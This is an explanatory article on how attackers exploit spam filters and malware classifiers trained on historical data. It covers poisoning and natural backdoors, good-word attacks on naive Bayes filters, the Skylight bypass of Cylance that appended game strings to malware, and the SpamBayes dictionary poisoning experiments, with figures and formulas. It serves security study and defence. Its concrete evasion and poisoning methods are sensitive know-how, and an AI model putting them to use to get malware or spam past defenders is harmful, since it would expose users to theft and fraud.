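# Backdoors in malware and spam classifiers trained on historical data, and how attackers exploit them

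## How filters learn from past mail and files, and where attackers can interfere

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail (ham). A malware detector sorts files into malicious software and harmless software (goodware). Many modern spam filters and malware detectors are machine-learning classifiers, programs that derive their sorting rules from labelled examples of past mail or files. They use features, which are measurable properties such as the words in a message or the number of sections in a program file. The pattern of features and labels in a classifier's past data is its historical distribution.

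Strangers supply much of that data. Anyone, including people who write spam and malware, can send an email or upload a file to the services from which security companies collect samples. Attackers can look for and exploit associations that a classifier has already learned, or add examples that teach it new ones. When an association leads a classifier to give any item with a certain pattern the verdict an attacker wants, researchers call the association a backdoor and the pattern its trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter. Research on planted backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers and later extended to malware detectors.

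### A malware detector, from upload to verdict

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) documented each step of building a public collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing detectors. Every day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they listed files that had just been submitted for the first time to VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus products on whatever a visitor uploads. According to VirusTotal, the original arrangement was that anyone could send a suspicious file and get a report, while antivirus companies received new samples in return.

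The labels came from those same antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days, looked up the verdicts again, and labelled a file malicious if five or more products without known business ties flagged it. They labelled a file goodware if no product flagged it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded files that met neither condition. The wait matters because no product flagged 6,315 of the malicious files at first. If files with no detections had been labelled harmless on the day of upload, all of these would have been counted as goodware.

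Next, a script reduces each file to 2,568 numbers. They describe its size, how random its bytes look, which telltale text patterns it contains, the contents of the headers that Windows reads when it loads a program, and any digital signature. This is static analysis, meaning that the file never runs, whereas dynamic analysis runs the file in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. Static analysis suits a first line of defence because it can finish before the user's computer runs the file.

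Training then searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on past examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the general form:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Here *x* stands for the features of one past item, *y* for its label, ℓ for the penalty for a wrong verdict, and ρ for a penalty on complicated rules, weighted by λ. Attackers can exploit this formula because every training example adds a term to the sum, whoever supplied it, and because any association that reduces errors on past data lowers the total, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

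Joyce and colleagues trained a malware detector on the first 52 weeks of files, using 500 rounds of decision trees, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files.

Vendors build commercial malware detectors in much the same way, but at a larger scale. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe a vendor that acquires labelled files from a threat feed (a stream of publicly submitted files and verdicts), adds a smaller set vetted by its own staff, trains a classifier and ships it to customers' machines. They say good performance requires tens to hundreds of millions of files. Malware is plentiful. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files detected per day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Goodware may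 be harder to cover, because companies write programs for their own use, popular software exists in dozens of versions, and different compilers turn the same source code into different files. A vendor needs examples of all this, and many of them come from public submissions.

### A mail filter and its reports

Microsoft's mail filter, Defender for Office 365, learns from reports of messages it misjudged, as Agarwal (2024) describes in *How your submissions to Defender for Office 365 are processed behind-the-scenes*. When a user or administrator reports a message, the system checks whether it belonged to a phishing drill, whether it passed sender authentication, and whether a local setting had overridden the filter. The system then scans the message again in case the filter now classifies it correctly. If it doesn't, automated and human graders examine the text, links and attachments, and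 their label is used to retrain the filter.

Gmail also learns from user reports. Umapathy and Somanchi (2015) told users that each click on "Report spam" or "Not spam" trains the filters. Google (2007) explained that when many people report a message, the system starts to block similar ones "pretty quickly".

Barreno and colleagues describe several ways to turn a message into numerical features. A filter can mark which words occur in the message, compare each word's frequency with its frequency in ordinary language, or count short sequences of characters. SpamBayes, the open-source filter they ran their own experiments on, uses words and similar tokens.

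### Why old data goes stale

The training formula assumes that new data comes from the same distribution as the training data. Concept drift violates this assumption. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites the standard definition of drift, a change over time in the relation between the input data and what is being predicted. In malware, some of this change is deliberate, because malware writers alter their files to escape detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that goodware changes too. A detector that nobody updates gets worse as both change.

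How much worse depends on careful testing. *DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a fair test: the training files must predate the test files, the test files must come from one time window, and the mix of malware and goodware must match the mix in the world. A common summary of performance over *N* successive windows is the area under time,

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{P_1 + P_N}{2} + P_2 + \dots + P_{N-1}\right)$$

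where each *P* is a score, such as accuracy, on the files of one window, and the first and last windows count half as much as the others. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months gets 0.7, although a test in the first month alone would have shown 0.9.

The evidence on drift from EMBER2024 is more mixed than the usual warnings suggest. Joyce and colleagues saw little loss in performance over the 12 weeks after training, but a clear loss on malware families absent from the training data. On those families, the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.997 to 0.899. Part of that fall comes from the different mix of files in the two tests. The test on new families had 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 harmless ones, while the main test had equal numbers of each. A detector that catches 94.48% of malware and wrongly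 flags 1% of harmless files would be right in about 99% of its alarms on the main test but in fewer than half on the new-family test, even if new families were no harder to catch than old ones. New families probably are harder to catch, but this score does not measure how much harder.

Companies retrain their classifiers to deal with drift, sometimes using tools that detect when new files no longer resemble old ones. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) shows the simplest version, which is to train on one time window, test on the next, and then train again. Each round needs new examples, which come from outside the company for both malware detectors and mail filters. NIST describes the same opening for attackers in industrial plants, which often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation because the machinery's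 signals shift over time. An intruder who imitates faulty sensors while this data is being collected can teach the detector to ignore the real attack.

### Evasion, poisoning and two kinds of backdoor

In a hypothetical example, a garden club's mail filter retrains every Sunday on the week's messages and members' spam reports. A lender wants to get adverts for overpriced loans into members' inboxes.

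In evasion, the lender changes the advert and leaves the filter alone. Words like "loan" and "approval" count against a message, so the lender tries synonyms until a version gets through. The next advert may need the same work again. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) stress in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that malware authors have less freedom. An image is still valid after any of its pixels are recoloured, but changing one instruction in a program can crash it or alter what it does, which may stop the malware from working.

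Poisoning changes the filter. Suppose the lender has fallen out with the club and sends its members a week of spam stuffed with the words "compost" and "seedlings". Members correctly report it as spam. On Sunday the filter learns to associate these words with spam, and on Monday it blocks the club's newsletter. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993, in a result cited by Barreno and colleagues, that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on new items at or below ε. For a 1% error rate, that is just under 1% of the data. The bound describes a worst case, in which the attacker may also choose the labels.

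A planted backdoor is a form of poisoning that is harder to notice. For several weeks the lender sends harmless gardening tips, each with the name of a made-up seed society at the bottom. Nobody reports them, so they enter the training data as ham, and the filter comes to associate the society's name with ham. The lender then puts the name, which serves as the trigger, under a loan advert so that the filter will let it through. All other mail gets the same verdicts as before, so the club has no reason to suspect anything. Severi and colleagues define the ideal backdoored malware detector as one that agrees with a cleanly trained detector on every ordinary file but calls malware harmless when the trigger is present. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and also put the trigger in the item meant to evade detection.

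An attacker who uses a natural backdoor does not have to plant anything in the training data. For example, a club's treasurer may have ended every message for ten years with the same line, which has never appeared in spam. The filter has learned from legitimate mail that the line indicates ham, so a lender who has seen one old newsletter can copy it into spam. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) informally defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a model trained on clean data by a standard procedure, where some fixed change to any input flips the model's verdict but a person would still put the input in its original class. Strictly speaking, using such a backdoor is evasion, but the lender can reuse the same line in every advert without searching for a new one. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues which found that, without some assumption about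 the attack, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

Both of the lender's poisoning campaigns were clean-label attacks, meaning that every added example, whether spam or harmless gardening tips, was labeled correctly. This is the realistic case for malware, because antivirus products, not submitters, label the files. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, however. In mail, a lender with an account can also influence the labels by pressing "Not spam". Agarwal gives this kind of risk as a reason Microsoft grades submissions, since trusting every one could be "a critical security loophole". Grading does not rule out attacks that use correct labels, though. Agarwal also warns of senders who first build a good reputation so that reviewers mark their mail as clean, and then use that reputation to get an attack through.

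### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. Later work still uses their terms. Causative attacks influence the training data, while exploratory attacks exploit a trained classifier without changing it. Integrity attacks get harmful items past the classifier, and availability attacks make it block legitimate ones. The table gives their spam-filter example for each combination.

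| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send innocent mail that uses the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter lets the campaign through | Send spam that also contains ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise spam with less suspicious words | Send spam under the victim's return address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

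The third axis runs from targeted attacks on one particular message to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages. The three axes give eight types of attack, although Barreno and colleagues treat each axis as a spectrum. They found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself, and suspect that someone who cannot alter the training data has easier ways to disrupt a mail system. Causative attacks fail if the filter does not retrain on the attacker's messages before the campaign starts.

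The garden club's ruined newsletter is a causative availability attack, and the reworded advert is an exploratory integrity attack. Planting a backdoor is a causative integrity attack, but it is harder to classify as targeted or indiscriminate, because the backdoor admits any advert, but only if it contains the trigger. NIST classifies backdoor poisoning separately from targeted poisoning.

### What an attacker can know about past data

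A lender who knows only that the club writes in English can list the words its mail might contain, but the club never uses most of them. If the lender also knows that it is a garden club, they can narrow the list to words that probably affect the filter's decisions. With a few hundred real messages, they can estimate which words appear often in ham and almost never in spam. A lender who has a copy of the training set and knows the learning method can reproduce the filter's rules.

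NIST divides this range into black-box attacks, with little or no knowledge of the system, white-box attacks, with full knowledge of data and model, and gray-box attacks in between. A common gray-box assumption is that the attacker has data distributed like the training data and knows which features the classifier uses. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in classifier on their own computer, and test attacks on it before using them on the real target. Attacks that work on the surrogate often work on the target too, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries between classes. An attacker without this knowledge can send test items to the target and see how it classifies them. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who knows enough may not need to do this. The defender then loses the warning that a run of odd test messages might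 have given.

Keeping training data secret offers limited protection, because the data has to represent the mail and files in circulation, and outsiders have also seen whatever circulates widely. Barreno and colleagues think keeping training data completely secret is impractical in most situations, and they prefer to overestimate what an attacker knows.

Public malware collections make it easy for an attacker to gain partial knowledge of a classifier's training data. MalShare's *Platform Statistics* listed 10.8 million samples and about 75,000 registered users in September 2026. VirusShare, another repository, held 41.7 million files when Joyce and colleagues counted. Both are collections of malware. Goodware is harder to get because legal restrictions often prevent its release. Joyce and colleagues could not publish their original files either, but they published the features and labels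 of all 3.2 million, the code that turns a file into features, and 14 trained classifiers, which is enough to build a surrogate model. None of this is any vendor's actual training set, which also contains files that only the vendor holds. For mail, researchers have long shared the correspondence of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

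## Words and strings that filters already trust: early spam filters and Cylance antivirus

A spammer who cannot alter a filter's training data can still exploit what the filter learned from it. The oldest method is to add words to the message. In January 2004, Delio (2004) reported that paragraphs of gibberish were becoming common in spam. Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, said that at least half of the spam he still bothered to look at contained some.

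### Why an innocent word lowers the score

Most statistical filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. Such a filter counts how often each word appeared in past spam and in past ham, then adds up one term for every word in a new message. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote the sum as

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ham})}$$

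where the first term reflects how much of all mail is spam and each *x* is a word or other feature of the message. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose "loan" appeared in 10% of the garden club's past spam and 0.5% of its ham. The word is 20 times as common in spam, so it adds log 20, or about 3, to the score. If "seedlings" appeared in 0.1% of spam and 2% of ham, it subtracts about 3, so one mention of "seedlings" cancels one mention of "loan". The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other, so "seedlings" counts as much at the bottom of a loan advert as in the club newsletter.

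Whether spammers could exploit this was disputed, and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions matched what they sold. Vendors of other kinds of filter said that added words worked, while a vendor of Bayesian filters said they had little effect. The best argument that spammers could not exploit this came from Paul Graham, the programmer whose 2002 essay had made these filters popular. He pointed out that a spammer needs words that are unusually common in one recipient's mail, such as friends' names or work jargon. Those words differ from person to person, and the spammer has no way to find them out.

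### Random words and common words

In 2004 Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and sent the variants through POPFile, a filter that users train on their own mail. Only 0.04% got through. Most dictionary words are rare in real correspondence, and spammers had already used them so much that a random word was more likely to make a message look like spam than like legitimate mail.

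Graham-Cumming got through by collecting feedback. Each test message contained a hidden remote image that let the sender detect when the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from the results which words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this method found a small set of words that worked. It was impractical for spammers, and a mail program can block it by refusing to load remote images.

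In the same year, Wittel and Wu compared the effects of adding random words and common English words to spam in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on public archives of 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages. They then took a very short advert that both filters caught and generated 1,000 variants for each of several numbers of added words. With 100 random words, SpamBayes classified 978 variants as "unsure" and none as ham. With 100 common words, it classified 943 as ham, and with 200, all of them. With 50 common words, it classified 984 as unsure and none as ham, although Graham-Cumming's review gives 50 as enough. Adding the original advert to the training data helped only a little, reducing the number of variants with 100 common words that passed as ham from 943 to 735.

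CRM114 caught every variant. Common words even tended to raise its spam score, perhaps because some formed sequences it had learned from spam.

The SpamBayes result surprised people who worked on the filter. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test advert had almost no header, which normally gives a filter much of its evidence, and that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common ones. The spam and ham also came from different collections, so the filter may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. When Meyer reran the test on public mail, the attack worked about as well as before, with 781 of 1,000 variants passing as ham after 100 words were added and 986 after 200. On Meyer's own mail, no variant passed as ham, however many words were added. With 400 added words, SpamBayes classified 827 variants as unsure under one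 training method and still classified more than 900 as spam under two others. Epler (2004), in the same discussion, looked up 100 common English words in a personal SpamBayes database and found that some were very spammy and few were more than slightly hammy.

One developer's mailbox is weak evidence, but the result matches Paul Graham's argument that a list suited to the average person's mail works badly for a particular person's.

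### One word, a thousand times

POPFile had a weakness that made the choice of word almost irrelevant. SpamBayes ignores whether a word appears once or a hundred times in a message, whereas POPFile counted every occurrence separately. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a spam message that POPFile had caught with odds of about 5,800 to 1 and added a single common word 1,000 times. In that user's past mail the word was close to neutral, with a probability of 0.5356 for ham and 0.4644 for spam. Each repetition shifted the odds by only about 15%, but a thousand of them multiply:

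$$5{,}800 \times \left(\frac{0.4644}{0.5356}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{-58}$$

POPFile passed the message as almost certain ham.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming put the success rate of such an attack at 50% to 80%, because that share of the most common English words leaned towards ham in the databases of long-time users. The figure is an estimate of how often a randomly chosen common word would work, not a count of delivered messages. The flaw is easy to repair, for instance by capping how often one word can count or ignoring words that are nearly neutral.

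Until someone repairs it, though, users make the problem worse by reporting the message as spam. Each report adds 1,000 to the word's spam count, and after a few reports the filter may start blocking ordinary mail, an effect that experimenters later tried to produce in SpamBayes. Getting more spam delivered by distorting a filter's statistics can take far more effort than adding words. In another of Graham-Cumming's tests, on a standard naive Bayes filter that retrained itself on every message, sending 341,700 extra junk messages got 101 of 3,417 spam messages through.

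### Good words from public text

Lowd and Meek gave the attacker a better way to choose words. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail volunteers, and tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. Like naive Bayes, a maximum entropy filter adds up one weight per feature, but it sets the weights to separate spam from ham as accurately as possible. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

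Their attacker has only a public archive of recent spam and some public English text, such as Reuters news articles from 1987 or word counts from Usenet discussion groups in 1992, and has never seen a Hotmail message. The attacker looks for words that are much more frequent in the English text than in the spam. The ranges in the table cover the different public texts. In the last two rows, the attacker can send test messages to the filter and see the verdicts.

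| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes spam easier to catch | Makes spam easier to catch |
| Most common words in public text | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words far more common in public text than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Test messages, first good words found | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
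| Test messages, best good words found | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

The third row best shows what an outsider can know about a filter's past data. An attacker using 17-year-old news stories as a guide to ordinary English mail could beat the naive Bayes filter with 112 words. Lowd and Meek calculated the no-feedback figures from average word weights rather than by sending spam, so a real campaign might need somewhat more or fewer words.

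An attacker who gets feedback from the filter starts with a message that it only just blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. The longer version of the attack also ranks the good words by strength, which is why it takes more than 60,000 tests. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

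The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to beat once the attacker had feedback. Its accuracy came partly from giving some features very large weights. Its strongest ham feature alone supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training the filter to use smaller weights raised the number of words an attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

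These results seem to conflict with the test on Meyer's own mail, where common words never got a message accepted as ham. Part of the difference is that Lowd and Meek chose their words better, and the rest is probably due to the filter. Each Hotmail volunteer had labelled only a few messages, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody. A shared filter learns the words that are common in everybody's ham, and those words can be found in public text. Paul Graham's argument was about personal filters, so it offers little reassurance to a provider that runs one filter for millions of people.

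Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only defence that worked. Searching for lists of unrelated words fails because the spammer can work the words into plausible sentences, and giving deliberately unreliable verdicts fails because the spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Before retraining, the attacks with feedback cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on a further 5,000 messages in which the spam contained good words, with extra weight on these recent examples, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This shows that a filter can unlearn the words on a known list. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that it can do so before the spammer finds a new list.

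### A game's text in malware

Malware detectors have an equivalent of good words. A program file contains strings, which are runs of readable text such as menu labels and error messages, and many detectors use them as features. Changing a program's instructions can break it, as Rosenberg and colleagues stressed, but text added to the end of a file never runs, so an attacker can add as much as they like.

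In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, used this against CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from Cylance, which had just become part of BlackBerry. Cylance marketed the product on its machine learning. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance had trained it on about a billion malicious and harmless files and retrained it roughly every six months.

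Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product classified files. It measured a file's properties and turned them into 7,000 numerical features. It also looked up each string it found in a large table, and each match raised or lowered some of those features. A small neural network then used the features to produce a score from -1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

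A second mechanism, which Cylance called "centroids", could then overrule the score. Cylance's patent *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019) describes the idea. Each file is a point in a space of features, and the classifier divides the space into a malicious part and a harmless part. Where a cluster of files with no known malware lies on the malicious side, the vendor draws a sphere around it, and any file inside the sphere counts as harmless. This works like a list of exceptions, but a file only has to be very similar to the trusted ones, not identical.

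Skylight's researchers first considered disguising malware as one of these trusted files, but quickly gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, many of them very hard to change. But they noticed that the list of exceptions had only a few dozen entries, and one was a well-known online game. They guessed from this that Cylance had retrained the classifier after wrongly flagging the game, and that the classifier might now favour text from files like it. They bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and added it to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. The score went from -852 to +999. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the research and write-up took about a week.

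### How often the bypass worked

Skylight then added the same text to the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, and all ten passed. It next tested 384 malicious files from online collections. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives the success rate as over 83%, and Vice gives it as about 84%, with the average score rising from -920 to 630 on the product's scale. When Skylight added the text more than once, the rate rose to 88.54% (340 of the 384 files).

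The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on security flaws with US government sponsorship, put the reported bypass rate at about 85%. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) also gives a figure of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Cylance did not say which files it had used or how it had modified them, so there is no way to tell whether the gap comes from the malware, the method or the definition of success. The note concluded that an attacker would need little effort either way.

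The company's first statement, which Packt reproduced, confirmed an issue and promised a quick fix. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. It described a technique for getting past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The disagreement is partly about the word "universal", which Skylight had used for a single method that works on almost any file. By Skylight's own figures, the product still caught about one file in nine. The claim about a single component is more substantial, since the product also used signatures and fixed rules. But when Skylight ran modified malware on virtual machines with the product switched on, no other component blocked it. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the machine learning took precedence in detection.

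Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible". Ashkenazy defended it by saying that the team did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability.

### Learned from goodware, or added by the vendor?

Many readers thought the flaw was the list of exceptions. Ashkenazy encouraged this view by telling Vice that the real problem was the extra weight the product gave to trusted programs. If that were the only problem, Cylance would have written a bad exception, and the case would show little about learning from past data.

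Skylight's own measurements suggest that the added text worked through the network rather than the exceptions. The exceptions depended on overall similarity, and malware with text added to the end still differs from a game in most respects. The scores also varied by degree. The WannaCry ransomware reached only 545, while Mimikatz reached almost the maximum, and repeating the text raised scores further. A network that weighs thousands of features should produce that pattern, but an exception should not, because a file is either inside a trusted sphere or outside it. Skylight also cut the text down to the strings that appeared in the classifier's own table, about 60 kilobytes out of 5 megabytes, and the bypass worked as well as before. Text from a second popular game worked too, although Skylight did not say whether that game was also on the list.

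Permeh's explanation to Vice fits this evidence. He said that in learning the attributes of good files, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". The Hotmail filters had the same error, since a few features that had been reliable signs of ham in the past were weighted heavily enough to outweigh everything else.

Skylight used the exceptions to decide where to look, and they probably share a cause with the bias. Ashkenazy guessed that Cylance kept wrongly flagging games, so it made the product trust them more, both by adding exceptions and by retraining the model. Nobody outside the company has seen the training data to confirm this. Whether the bypass came from the exceptions or the learned bias, it counts as a natural backdoor, since nobody planted it and one fixed addition worked on most malware. But the cause affects the repair, because a vendor can delete a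 bad exception quickly, while retraining the model not to trust game-like text could bring back the false alarms on games.

Cylance said it had added tampering checks to the part of the product that reads files, changed the classifier to detect when some features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It did not mention the exceptions. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features were "almost certainly" enough for an attacker to evade the classifier. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

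Cylance told the center at the end of July that it had fully fixed the problem. On 7 September Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it could not check the company's assurance about the business edition. Other vendors have since tried to prevent such attacks. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* describes a system that generates large numbers of modified malware files and adds them to the training data, much as Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on spam full of good words.

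## The SpamBayes experiments: disabling a mail filter with one percent of its training mail

POPFile users who reported spam stuffed with one common word could accidentally train the filter to block their ordinary mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues deliberately tried to cause similar damage to SpamBayes, which ignores repetition of a word within a message. They saw two reasons an attacker might want a filter to block legitimate mail. A spammer benefits if the filter blocks so many real messages that its owner switches it off, and a company bidding for a contract might want to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the customer.

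The researchers chose SpamBayes partly because it relies on machine learning alone and partly because people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same method, so similar attacks may work on them. SpamAssassin also applies hand-written rules, which should limit the damage.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks the header and body of a message into tokens, which are words, parts of web addresses and other short strings. It then works out how strongly past mail links each token to spam. If the training set has $N_S$ spam and $N_H$ ham messages, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ of them contain the token *w*, the raw score is

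$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A token that has appeared only in ham scores 0, and one that has appeared only in spam scores 1.

On this formula alone, a single spam message could give a new word the highest possible score. SpamBayes therefore pulls the scores of rare tokens towards a neutral value *x*:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here *N(w)* is the number of training messages that contain the token, and *s* sets the strength of the pull. Nelson's thesis *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) gives the defaults as *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. With these values, a token found in only one training message, a spam, scores 0.75, and a token found in ten, all spam, scores about 0.95.

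To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent significance tests:

$$S = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big), \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big)$$

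$$I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the calculation, and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. *S* is close to 1 when the tokens look like spam, and *H* is close to 1 when they look like ham. (The letters follow Nelson's thesis; the 2008 paper swaps them.) If the evidence conflicts, *S* and *H* largely cancel out and the message score *I* is near the middle.

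By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if *I* is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure in between. Nelson and colleagues consider classifying ham as unsure nearly as bad as classifying it as spam. If most mail is unsure, the user has to sort it by hand and the filter saves no time.

### The contamination assumption

The attack works only if the victim trains the filter on mail the attacker sends, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. They consider an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it about once a week. The attacker controls the body of each message but not the header, and the filter always trains on these messages as spam.

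This is realistic because the attack messages are spam. An organisation that trains on all incoming mail will include them automatically, and one that labels its mail by hand will correctly mark them as spam. Some users train only on messages that the filter misclassified, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies. The labels are correct in each case, so this is a clean-label attack.

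### Why the best attack message contains every word

Take the simplest case, in which the attacker sends one message *a*, the filter learns it as spam, and then a legitimate message *m* arrives. The attacker does not know exactly what *m* will contain, but has some idea of how likely each word is. Call these probabilities *p*. The attacker wants to choose the words of *a* to make the expected score of the next message as high as possible:

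$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\left[I_a(m)\right]$$

Nelson and colleagues solve this with two observations. First, adding a word to the attack message changes only that word's score, so the attacker never has to trade one word off against another. Second, raising the score of any word in *m* cannot lower the overall score of *m*. Every extra word therefore either helps or does nothing, so the best attack message contains every word that the victim's ham may contain.

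The less the attacker knows, the longer that message must be. In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows only that the victim reads English, so has to treat all English words alike and include a whole dictionary. An attacker who knows what a particular message will say can use the focused attack, which needs only the words of that message. Most attackers would fall between these two cases, with a rough idea of the victim's vocabulary.

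Nelson later showed that the second observation is not quite true, because SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. If the attack raises a mildly hammy word into that range, the word drops out of the calculation, and the message may then look even more like ham. Finding the best set of words would require knowing future mail exactly and solving a hard combinatorial problem. Including every word in the attack is optimal only against a simplified filter that uses all tokens.

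A second exception can occur when spam vastly outnumbers ham. The raw score treats the two as equally common, so including a word in the attack messages can give that word a lower score than leaving it out would. This requires at least seven times as much spam as ham, and far more if the attacker sends many messages. Nelson reports that none of the experiments met these conditions.

### Rare words move furthest

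Suppose the garden club has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and then receives 101 attack messages that each contain the whole dictionary. They make up 1% of the new total. The word "dibber", a tool for making planting holes, has appeared in 20 ham messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. After retraining it is

$$\frac{101/5{,}101}{101/5{,}101 + 20/5{,}000} \approx 0.83$$

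The word "meeting" has appeared in 1,000 ham and 50 spam messages. The attack raises its raw score only from 0.05 to 0.13, because 101 extra spam messages are few compared with 1,000 ham messages. A word that the club has never received before starts at the neutral 0.5 and ends at 0.995, even after smoothing. With equal amounts of ham and spam, a word starts to count as evidence of spam roughly when the attack messages outnumber the ham messages that contain it. Just 21 attack messages would have been enough to raise the score of "dibber" above 0.5.

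The effect on a new message depends on its mix of words. If its only informative tokens are ten words like "dibber", its score rises from almost 0 to 0.99, and the filter labels it spam. If it also has ten words like "meeting", the score reaches only about 0.36, and the filter labels it unsure.

Rare words are the easiest for an attacker to turn into evidence of spam, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next message. The attacker can overcome this with a long list of words, provided it contains the rare words that people really use.

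### What one percent did

Nelson and colleagues tested the attacks on a public collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages, assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The ham came from Enron, whose mail is easier to poison than other data, as a later section explains. The spam came from elsewhere, but the collection's creators took care not to leave obvious signs of this. Such signs were a weakness of the test by Wittel and Wu.

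The main experiment used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and ten-fold cross-validation. The experimenters divided the messages into ten parts, trained the filter on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They then added attack messages to the training mail and measured how much more ham the filter got wrong. The attack messages had only a marginal effect on how it classified spam.

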